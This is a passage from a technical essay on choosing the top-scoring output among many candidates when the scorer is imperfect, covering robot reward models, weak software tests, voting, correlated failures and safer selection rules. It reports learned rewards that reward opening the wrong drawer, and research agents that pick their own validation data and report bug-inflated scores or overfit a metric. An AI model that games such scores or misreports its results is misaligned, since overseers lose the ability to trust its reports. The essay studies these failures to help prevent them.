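Missed unsafe choices also became more common with the other two errors, rising from 17 to 50 when the predicted arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong. These counts come from ordinary selection by the combined score, but the safety-first rule would have made the same choices. Movements with no predicted violations all share the best possible safety score, so one that wins on the combined score must have the most progress among them, and it also wins under the safety-first rule.

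Khattar and colleagues conclude that no rule based on the verifier's own predictions can filter out these choices. If a safe movement and an unsafe one have the same predicted path, a filter that sees only the prediction has to keep both or reject both. But predictions contain more than a yes or no about violations. A filter could demand that the arm stay 20 cm away from every predicted obstacle, which would probably remove some missed unsafe choices at the price of rejecting many safe movements. To remove only the unsafe ones, the system needs information that the verifier doesn't have. (Softer selection and reweighted scores helped in some of the settings.)

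### A critic that rewards the wrong drawer

Real verifiers have unintentional errors. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied Robometer, a reward model that scores a robot's attempt from camera images and the instruction. They used it to train a robot policy, not to select among candidates. The task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet.

Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the researchers trained instead on the simulator's own record of whether the right drawer had opened, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. On a physical robot arm, wrong-drawer failures also rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials after training with Robometer.

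Before training, successful attempts had an average Robometer score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Most failed attempts barely moved anything and scored low, so a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time. But it outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. Someone who checked only the reward model's overall accuracy and the rising success rate would have missed this weakness.

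Best-of-n should have the same effect. With two candidates, selection multiplies the frequency of any class of outputs by twice the class's average rank, so the class becomes more common if its average rank is above one half. Suppose, to simplify, that Robometer always scores successes and wrong-drawer failures above all other failures but doesn't separate the two. With four candidates, the success rate would then rise from 17% to 43%, and the wrong-drawer rate from 14% to 35%.

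Luo and colleagues turned this into a check to run before training. They sampled attempts from the untrained policy, labeled the outcomes, and tested whether a bad outcome scored higher on average than the attempts it would replace. In a second task, where the robot had to stack one of two cubes, the check predicted trouble in one of three arrangements. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and lowered it to zero in the other two. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training.

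They also corrected the reward. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its starting place, rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer, so opening the wrong drawer earned no reward. Success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points, and the change in wrong-drawer failures was within the margin of error.

### Planning with a learned reward

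*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studies planners that generate many variations on a plan, score them with a learned reward model, and carry out an average of them weighted towards the highest scores. At the strongest settings this is close to best-of-n. In one simulated task, a policy that imitated demonstrations opened a drawer in every run, with an average true return of 898. When a planner searched around that policy using a reward model trained on 300 human comparisons, the average return fell 76%, to 216, and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs.

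They tested plain best-of-n as well. The candidates were copies of the imitating policy's movement with random noise added, and the verifier had learned from comparisons generated by a program:

| Task | One noisy movement | Best of 16, verifier trained on 500 comparisons | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 755 | 530 | 898 |
| Sliding a plate | 878 | 375 | 1,111 |

With 2,000 comparisons instead of 500, best-of-n beat a single noisy movement at every n tested. Selection could gain little in this setup, since even the perfect verifier only recovered the performance lost to noise. Even so, choosing by the weaker verifier was much worse than not choosing at all.

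The usual accuracy check did not reveal the problem here either. On the drawer task, the planner's reward model trained on 500 comparisons ordered 88% of unseen pairs correctly, but its scores for the plans the planner generated had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return. Those plans differed only slightly from one another, so they were harder to rank than the test pairs.

The human comparisons had the same weakness. They agreed with the true ranking on almost 98% of the pairs where the person picked a winner, but the person marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call. When the researchers used the true return to pick the winner in all 300 pairs, the planner opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but it never opened the drawer when they left out those 55 pairs.

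Bakshi and Bose also calculate that, in the worst case, the top plan's lead over the average is too high by σ√(n − 1), where n is the number of plans and σ is the standard deviation of their errors. This happens when nearly all the error falls on the winner. For 256 plans, the lead could be too high by about 16σ. If the scores are normally distributed, the winner leads the average by only about 2.8 standard deviations of the score. Unless more is known about the errors, a larger n therefore makes the guarantee worse.

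Harder search did not always lower the return. On the window-opening task, it raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, regardless of how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. On the drawer task, the researchers kept the total at 500 comparisons but took half of them from the planner's own attempts, which raised the return under hard search from 504 to 834.

### Programs that pass weak tests

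A system can keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. The recovery block works the same way and has the same limit, since more attempts don't address faults that the tests can't detect. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how low that limit can be.

Suppose that 20% of a model's programs are correct, that correct programs always pass the tests, and that 5% of wrong programs pass too. Out of 100 programs, 20 correct and 4 wrong ones pass, so a program that passes is correct 83% of the time. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but a passing program is still correct 83% of the time. For a weaker model with only 5% correct programs, the figure is 51%. Even with unlimited attempts, this model does worse than one that is right 60% of the time on its first try. Best-of-n has the same limit if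 the score is pass or fail and the system breaks ties at random.

Over a mixture of tasks, the share of wrong programs among those that pass also rises with the number of attempts. Take an equal number of easy tasks, where 90% of programs are correct, and hard ones, where 1% are. Let 5% of wrong programs pass in both cases, and let the system return nothing if no attempt passes. The last column counts a correct program as +1 and a wrong one as −1:

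| Attempts allowed | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program | Returns nothing | Net value per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 2.7% | 51.8% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 50.2% | 5.1% | 44.7% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 51.9% | 11.3% | 36.8% | 0.41 |
| 50 | 57.7% | 39.9% | 2.3% | 0.18 |

The system solves most of the easy tasks on the first attempt, so nearly all the later attempts are on hard tasks, where most programs that pass are wrong. Two attempts are best if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, and one attempt is best if it does four times as much harm.

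Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, with its original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as the standard of correctness. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts. Weaker models also had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed, and several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of attempts. But for some models the share of wrong programs rose only slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low.

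People wrote these tests, but many systems have to rely on tests written by a model. Choosing the program that passes the most model-written tests can also work less well with more candidates. On the MBPP programming problems, *ACES* (2026) reports that this method picked a correct program 70.8% of the time from 20 candidates and 68.6% from 200.

Weak tests are also a problem for larger software. *SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench, partly by inventing plausible wrong edits and looking for tests that would catch them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 edits that had passed the original tests, or about 20%. Some of the rejected edits may have been correct. In the first version of the new tests, those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of one particular solution and had to be revised or removed.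 *UTBoost* (2025) examined only tasks whose original tests it had found inadequate. On those tasks, 28.4% of the passing edits were wrong in one version of the benchmark and 15.7% in another.

### Research agents and validation scores

Some AI agents do machine learning research by writing programs that train models. The agents test each model on validation data kept apart from the training data and submit the one with the best validation score, which is a proxy for performance on a hidden test.

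Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave agents 24 hours per competition on a set of past data science competitions. In one setup, the agent made independent attempts and submitted the one with the best validation score. On average, the submitted attempt was 6.8 percentile points below the attempt with the best hidden test score, the largest gap among the four search strategies compared. When the agent worked in one long session, the gap was 1.9 points, possibly because it used the same validation procedure throughout. The gap measures regret, the shortfall from the best available attempt, and doesn't show whether results decline as n grows. It also slightly exaggerates the loss, because the best test score was partly due to luck.

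Longer searches can also stop improving results. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, let agents choose their own validation data and report their own scores. The average result was at the 56.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 56.3rd after 72. When the researchers fixed the validation data in advance, hid the answers and calculated the scores outside the agents' control, the result rose from the 71.8th percentile to the 76.0th over the same period.

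The researchers blame the earlier stall on noisy evaluation, not memorization of the validation data. Choosing the final model on completely fresh data made little difference, which supports their explanation. But the new procedure also stopped agents from reporting scores inflated by bugs, and the researchers had seen a bug produce a perfect validation score. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of bugs from that of noise.

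An agent that keeps revising its work to improve one score can bring that score close to perfect without doing any better on new cases. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to estimate an AI model's result on a full benchmark from only 32 of the benchmark's tasks. Over 34 attempts, the error on the six models used for validation fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, rose slightly, from 3.90 to 4.00.

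The true value can fall even without repeated revision. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, had a language model write programs that find recurring patterns in DNA, each in a fresh session with no knowledge of the others. Smith scored the programs on 15 artificial datasets and then on 53 real ones. In a pool of 114 programs, the one with the highest score on the artificial data did badly on the real data. Larger batches drawn from this pool contained that program more often, and the average real performance of the program chosen by artificial score fell. If a base policy wrote such a program once in 114 tries, best-of-15 would return it about 12% of the time and best-of-100 about 59% of the time. A second pool, written with different instructions, had no such program, and the chosen program's real performance rose with batch size and then levelled off.

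## Whether choosing the top scorer defeats redundancy

Engineers duplicate parts so that one failure does no harm. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the benefit of this redundancy depends on how independent the failures are. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they all fail together 10% of the time, as often as one safeguard would alone.

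A system that draws 64 candidates looks redundant in the same way. How much protection it gives depends on which failures are independent of each other and how many failures it takes to cause harm.

### Three kinds of independence

*Independence between draws* means that, for a given task, knowing the quality of one candidate doesn't help predict the quality of the next. Draws are automatically independent when the model writes every answer from scratch. The coverage formula for a single task requires only this independence.

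*Independence between failures* means that candidates don't tend to fail on the same tasks. It can be missing even when the draws are independent. Suppose a model always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half. If one candidate fails, every other candidate for that task fails too. Majority voting relies on independence between failures. With many draws from one model, a vote returns the model's most common answer, so the vote's error rate approaches the share of tasks on which that answer is wrong.

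*Independence between failures and scoring errors* means the scorer is no more likely to miss the model's own mistakes than other mistakes. Best-of-n, like the recovery block, needs this independence because it relies on the score to keep bad candidates out.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for this last kind. Let b be the probability that a model makes a certain mistake on a task, and t the probability that the checker misses it. Both vary from task to task. If the model and the checker err independently on any given task, the share of tasks on which a mistake gets through is

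average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

Suppose the model errs on 2% of tasks and the checker misses 5% of mistakes. If the two failure rates have zero covariance across tasks, 0.1% of tasks end in an undetected mistake. Now suppose that both kinds of failure occur only in a difficult tenth of the tasks, where the model errs 20% of the time and the checker misses half of the mistakes. The averages are still 2% and 5%, but undetected mistakes now occur on 1% of tasks, ten times as many. Ghanem calls this factor the coincident-failure ratio. A ratio of 1 means independence.

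### How independently programs fail

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 programs from a single specification for an anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had passed several million tests.

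Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults affected more than one program, and all the shared faults that the researchers had analysed by then occurred at both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when the computer rounds.

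Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest that testing may remove unusual faults more easily and leave the common ones behind. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Some of its proponents criticised the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that these critics misdescribed it.

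Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 models, and had each model write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million further inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three.

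The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. In that case, a group of three fails on all 419 if it contains at least two of the 18, which is true of 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups. These shared failures would average 131 per group, compared with 157 per single program, so voting would have removed only about a sixth of them. The improvement therefore seems to have come mainly from the other failures, practically all of which voting removed. Most of those came from one program that failed 10,469 times.

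The shared fault was in how programs checked two conditions in the specification, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. They got the answer wrong when the points formed an obtuse triangle, because a smaller circle also contains them.

This evidence covers one specification, and the programs came from many different models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 contest problems and 12 models. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, as the candidates in best-of-n usually do, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Asking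 for unconventional solutions made little difference. No combination was more reliable than the best single model.

Programs that fail different tests may still share a fault. For one problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 patterns of failed tests among 34 faulty programs. Most of the programs made the same mistake of relying on general features of the input instead of its structure. Several used only overall quantities, such as the dimensions of a grid, although the answer depended on how the values were arranged.

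Testing cannot show whether very reliable programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in ten billion runs. Confirming a rate that low would take about 30 billion runs without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical software requires.

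### How much thirty answers are worth

For questions with numerical answers, a simple formula shows what shared errors cost. Suppose each of n answers has an error with mean 0 and variance 1, and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent errors has variance 1/m, so the n answers are worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For r = 0 this equals n. For any positive r, it can never exceed 1/r, however large n becomes.

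Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured r on 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated. Fifteen language models answered each question about 350 times. For a given question and set of instructions, the deviations of two answers from the model's average were practically uncorrelated, but that average was often wrong by a large factor. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes thirty answers equivalent to 1.1 answers with independent errors. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591, which makes thirty equivalent to 1.65.

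Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the typical error by 1.7%. Without the error shared by all of a model's answers to a question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. When copies of a model discussed their answers over three rounds, their disagreement shrank by 93%, but the shared error barely changed. Close agreement among candidates was therefore no sign that they were right. All 15 models were fairly small, most with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

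The formula applies to averages. It doesn't give the effective number of candidates in best-of-n, where one unusually good answer is enough if it gets the highest proxy score.

Shared errors also limit voting on multiple-choice questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

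At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answer. The figure is weak evidence for that, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75^15). High coverage is easy to get with so few options, and all the difficulty is in choosing the right answer from the models' outputs.

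### Why one overrated failure is enough

The argument that top-score selection defeats redundancy has three premises:

1. Redundancy protects a system when harm requires several parts to fail at once.
2. Best-of-n returns a bad output whenever one candidate is an overrated failure, however many good candidates there are.
3. Each further candidate is another chance to draw an overrated failure.

It follows that extra candidates can add risk.

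Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that fits the first premise. Two separately written programs controlled the traffic around Gothenburg, and if their results differed, the signals turned red. A wrong result could turn a signal green only if both programs made the same mistake. Best-of-n doesn't compare the candidates with each other, so if 63 agree and one differs, it still picks the one that differs if that one has the highest score.

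The second premise omits that an overrated failure requires two errors. The model has to produce a bad candidate, and the scorer has to rank it above the good ones. Best-of-n therefore has some redundancy between the model and the scorer, but the number of errors required stays at two however large n is. By contrast, a majority vote among 101 candidates goes wrong only if at least 51 of them fail.

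The conclusion says only that extra candidates *can* add risk, since they also make it less likely that every candidate is bad. A small model shows how these effects combine. Let each candidate be visibly bad with probability v, meaning that it scores below every good candidate. Let it be an overrated failure with probability q, and otherwise good. Best-of-n returns a bad output if all n candidates are visibly bad or if at least one is an overrated failure. These two events can't both happen, so the probability of a bad output is

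v^n + 1 − (1 − q)^n.

For v = 0.3 and q = 0.001:

| Candidates (n) | All visibly bad | At least one overrated failure | Chosen output is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% | 30.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 358 | practically 0 | 30.1% | 30.1% |

The first few candidates reduce the error rate a lot. Each one after the sixth raises it, but it doesn't return to the rate for a single draw until there are about 358 candidates. Making overrated failures much rarer raises the best n only a little. If they make up one in a million candidates instead of one in a thousand, the best n rises from 6 to 12, and the error rate at 12 is about one in 80,000.

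The table counts all bad outputs equally. An engineer may care more about overrated failures, because users notice a crash sooner than they notice corrupted data. If an overrated failure does 100 times as much damage as a visible one, the best n is 2. Above about 210 times, a single draw is safest, because the risk of an overrated failure rises with every added candidate.

This growth comes from ranking the candidates. If the system instead returned the first candidate to pass a test that let through both good candidates and overrated failures, it would return an overrated failure about 0.14% of the time, whether there were 10 candidates or 100.

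The model is pessimistic in assuming that an overrated failure outscores every good candidate, however many there are. If additional candidates include better ones that outscore the failure, the risk grows more slowly, as in the earlier examples with thin-tailed errors. The model shows how selection can go wrong, but we need measured scores to tell whether it does. In the robot simulations, unsafe selections that the verifier had predicted to be safe became more frequent as the number of candidates, n, increased, but much less than proportionally.

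### The same candidates under a majority vote

Suppose the system takes a vote among the same candidates, 30.1% of which are bad. Suppose also that all bad candidates for a task give the same wrong answer, which makes the vote more likely to fail.

| Candidates (n) | Best-of-n | Vote, independent failures | Vote, shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 30.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 21.7% | 28% |
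| 7 | 0.7% | 12.7% | 26% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 1.8% | 25% |
| 101 | 9.6% | 0.001% | 25% |

If failures are independent, voting overtakes best-of-n at about 23 candidates and keeps improving as more are added. With fewer candidates, best-of-n is much better, because the scorer can discard a visibly bad candidate that voting would count as a full vote.

For overrated failures alone, which the scorer doesn't detect, the order is reversed from the start. If they occur once in a thousand draws, two or more of three independent candidates are overrated failures about three times in a million, whereas best-of-3 returns one about three times in a thousand. The vote therefore makes these failures rarer than in a single draw, as redundancy is supposed to, while best-of-n makes them more common.

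The last column uses a model of shared errors from Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. Each voter errs when a hidden, normally distributed quantity passes a cutoff. A share ρ of its variance is common to all voters, and the rest is individual. With very many voters, the individual parts average out, and the majority is wrong whenever the common part pushes each voter's chance of error above one half. If a single voter is right with probability p, the error rate of the vote approaches

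Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below x. For p = 0.699 and ρ = 0.6, this is 25%. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that the same limit holds for the best possible rule that sees only the votes, so more elaborate ways of counting don't help. They also show that picking the most accurate models for a committee is guaranteed to be best only if their errors are independent.

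A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Li and Hai had 28 language models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. The correlation between openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6. The median correlation between repeated judgments by the same model was 1.00, and a vote among three such judgments was hardly better than a single judgment.

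Mistakes shared across draws from one model therefore weaken the case for replacing best-of-n with voting, but they also limit best-of-n. If every candidate is visibly bad on 5% of tasks, no way of choosing among them gets the error rate below 5%. However, shared mistakes can also make the risk of choosing an overrated failure rise more slowly as n grows. Suppose one draw in a thousand is an overrated failure, but all of these failures occur on 1% of tasks, where they make up one draw in ten. Best-of-100 then returns an overrated failure on about 1% of tasks, instead of the 9.5% expected if every task had the same failure rate.

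A good scorer can also find a right answer that a majority vote would miss. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that majority voting gets wrong even though at least one candidate answer is right. Their method merges the candidates' reasoning into a tree and has a language model compare the steps where the branches diverge. It recovered the right answer in 65% of such cases on grade-school arithmetic and 82% on competition mathematics.

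Over all questions, the method was about 3 percentage points more accurate than voting. An ordinary judge model, which compared the answers without the tree, did slightly worse than voting on average in three of four systems and about as well in the fourth. Replacing a vote with a judge can therefore improve accuracy, but doesn't always.

Voting also requires outputs with matching answers, so it doesn't work for essays. For many tasks where engineers use best-of-n, the practical alternative to choosing by score is sampling a single output, and a fair comparison has to include it.

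### The unilateralist's curse

A similar problem arises when several people can each start an initiative that affects everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, suppose that all of them want the common good and each acts on their own judgment. The initiative then goes ahead more often than it should, because one person who overestimates its value is enough to start it. The paper calls this the *unilateralist's curse*. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, introduces it through the winner's curse in auctions.

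Suppose five people decide independently. Each approves a harmful initiative 10% of the time and a beneficial one 80% of the time.

| Approvals needed | Harmful initiative goes ahead | Beneficial initiative goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | practically always |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 94% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 33% |

The 41% is 1 − 0.9^5, the same expression as for overrated failures in best-of-n. In both cases, a single error in one direction decides the outcome, and errors in the other direction don't cancel it.

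However, the unilateralist's curse, like an auction, involves many judges and one action, while best-of-n has one judge and many possible actions. In best-of-n, a good candidate can prevent harm by outscoring a bad one, whereas a person who decides against an initiative doesn't stop the others from going ahead. The people in Bostrom and colleagues' example can also all decline, so that nothing happens, but best-of-n always returns an output.

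Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. Requiring more approvals, as in the table, is one way to apply this principle, but it makes good initiatives fail more often. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay arguing against the principle, points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a blog post that builds on Bostrom and colleagues' paper without rejecting it, argues that people can draw conclusions from what others do. Someone who notices that nobody else has acted has a reason to doubt their own estimate.

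The number of approvals to require depends on how harmful a wrong approval is compared with a wrong rejection. In Li and Hai's experiment, choosing the number on this basis reduced the average loss by 13% compared with a simple majority. Allowing for shared errors as well reduced it by another 3 percentage points.

### Scorers that resemble the model

In the two-failure model, the lowest achievable error rate depends on q, the rate of overrated failures, which is higher when the scorer shares the model's blind spots. In the earlier example, the model makes subtle mistakes on 2% of tasks and the scorer misses 5% of mistakes. If the mistakes and the misses are independent, q is 0.1%, and the lowest error rate is 0.7%, reached with six candidates. If both concentrate on the same difficult tasks, q is 1% even though the scorer's average accuracy is the same, and the lowest error rate is between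 4% and 5%, reached with four candidates.

There is reason to expect such overlap when one language model grades another. Ghanem cites experiments in which models used as judges recognised their own outputs and rated them higher than people did. Others found that judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that different models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable.

Using another company's model as the scorer does not guarantee independence, because companies train on overlapping public text and some models are modified versions of the same original. Ghanem recommends measuring the overlap by comparing how often the scorer misses the model's own mistakes with how often it misses mistakes from an unrelated source. If it misses 50% of the model's own mistakes and 5% of the others, the coincident-failure ratio is 10. The two sets of mistakes need to be about equally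 difficult, or the ratio will also reflect the difference in difficulty. The test has to be repeated whenever either model changes.

Some checks don't depend on a language model's judgment. A program that detects memory errors, or one that verifies a mathematical proof, doesn't share the biases of the model that wrote the code. Ghanem regards such checks as the best source of independence where they apply. But each covers only certain kinds of mistake, and none can detect that the specification describes the wrong behavior.

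Human reviewers are not automatically independent either, because a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict first may adopt its assumptions. In one experiment that Ghanem describes, people who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more confident that it was secure. Having reviewers form their own opinion before they see the verdict reduces the problem.

### Using the same check twice

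An engineer who wants to know whether the chosen output is safe to use can't treat its high score as a second check, because the system chose the output for that score.

In the example with v = 0.3 and q = 0.001, suppose the scorer has a pass mark that good candidates and overrated failures reach and visibly bad ones don't. Of the single random candidates that pass, 0.14% are bad. The best of 100 candidates practically always passes, and 9.5% of the time it is bad. The same result from the same scorer goes with a risk 67 times as high. (Someone who saw the exact score and knew how often outputs with that score are bad would not need to know n, as in Senn's simulation. A bare "passed" hides that information.)

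Repeating the check with the same scorer gives the same answer, so it adds no evidence. A different check can help a lot. Suppose a second check passes every good output and misses 5% of the bad outputs that the first scorer overrated. Then only 0.5% of the best-of-100 outputs that also pass the second check are bad. This rises to 5% if the second check resembles the first and misses half of the overrated outputs.

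An engineer has to measure the second check's miss rate on the mistakes that reach it after selection. Two checks may each miss 5% of ordinary mistakes, but the mistakes that reach the second check are mostly ones the first has already missed, and choosing the top scorer makes those more common.

Knight and Leveson generated a different set of 200 acceptance tests for each of their 27 programs, because a shared set would have removed the same faults from every program and made the surviving programs look more independent than programs usually are. In best-of-n, the same scorer normally rates all candidates, so any faults it can't detect remain in all of them. A vote among the top-scoring candidates can then be unanimous and wrong, because the only failures left are those the scorer rates highly.

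## Rules that trust the top score less

A system can rely less on the highest score without changing its base policy or scorer. The simplest way is to draw fewer candidates. Other rules keep a large batch but make the choice partly random, or penalize outputs that look unfamiliar.

### Stopping near the peak

If the average true value rises with n and then falls, the system should stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues locate the peak with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of outputs that have both a proxy score and a true value, which could come from a stronger reward model that is too slow for everyday use. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to ranks and finds where the slope of the best-of-n integral is zero. The derivative of n u^(n−1) with respect to n is (1 + n log u) u^(n−1), so the peak satisfies

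∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0,

where Q is the calibration curve. An engineer has to collect the labels only once, as long as later tasks resemble the labelled ones. The equation also holds at the bottom of a curve that falls and then rises, so it's worth checking which kind of point the algorithm has found.

Gui and colleagues use labels more cautiously, changing n only when there is evidence of trouble. For each of the 65 combinations of task and reward model described earlier, they checked one half of the problems. If the top-ranked answers there were correct less often than average, they capped n at the value that worked best on that half. On the other half, this raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points over best-of-32, averaged over all 65 combinations. Nearly all of the gain came from the six Python combinations that failed the check, where accuracy rose by 9.2 points.

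Yano and colleagues' rule needs no labels. After the first 32 candidates for a task, it fits two normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the other distribution has the larger spread, the rule computes the crossover n* from the formula given earlier, stops after drawing that many candidates, and returns the highest scorer. With the reward model most prone to overoptimization, the rule beat best-of-n on the affected problems and used far fewer candidates. On problems where accuracy kept rising, it did not improve accuracy.

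The rule can fail in three ways. If wrong answers score higher on average than correct ones, it treats the wrong answers as correct. It can't stop before 32 candidates, which is too many for the Python combinations, where the best n was 1 or 2. Even with perfect estimates, n* can be far above the best n, as in the earlier example, where n* was 260 and the best n was 15.

### Soft best-of-n

*Soft best-of-n* draws n candidates and picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. Candidate i, with score sᵢ, wins with probability

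exp(λsᵢ) / (exp(λs₁) + … + exp(λsₙ)).

At λ = 0, every candidate has the same chance, so the rule is equivalent to drawing once from the base policy. As λ grows without limit, the rule approaches best-of-n, which always picks the top scorer. In between, a one-point lead multiplies a candidate's odds by e^λ, so doubling all the scores has the same effect as doubling λ.

If all scores lie within a range of width R, no candidate's weight can be more than e^(λR) times the average weight in its batch. Soft best-of-n therefore makes an output at most e^(λR) times as likely as it would be in a single draw from the model, however many candidates the system draws. This limit is useful only if λR is small. With R = 10 and λ = 1, it is about 22,000.

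HedgeTune can also set λ, raising it until higher-ranked outputs among those the rule returns no longer tend to have higher true values. If the score is misleading throughout, the best λ is zero. In one simulation, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relationship between proxy score and true value for the top 5% of 60,000 answers to a single prompt. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true value than best-of-n.

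In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) analyze how far the rule falls short of the best policy when scores and true values are bounded. Their measure of scoring error is the average squared error when λ is zero and approaches the square of the largest error as λ grows, so a single badly overrated output matters more under greedy selection. They find that softening helps most when the proxy is poor.

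Softening wastes information when the proxy is good. Gui and colleagues compared their limit on n with a version of soft best-of-n that uses ranks instead of scores. On the six troubled Python combinations, the two methods gained equally. Over all 65 combinations, the soft version gained 0.68 points and the limit gained 0.85, which implies that the soft version gained about 0.2 points less on average on the other 59.

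### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which has one. The system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. Averaging n u^(n−1) over the random n gives the density of the winner's rank:

(μu + 1) e^(μ(u−1)).

This is very close to the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, if the scores are ranks. For the same average score, the two KL divergences differ by at most 0.007 nats. An engineer can approximate the results of training with different penalties by changing μ, without training a model.

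Best-of-Poisson does little to avoid bad outputs with high proxy scores, because it still picks the top scorer in each batch. Its average true value is an average of the best-of-n results for different n, so it can't exceed the result for the best fixed n.

### Quantilizers

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top fraction q of the base policy's outputs. In practice, a system can draw 100 candidates, keep the ten with the highest scores, and return one of them at random.

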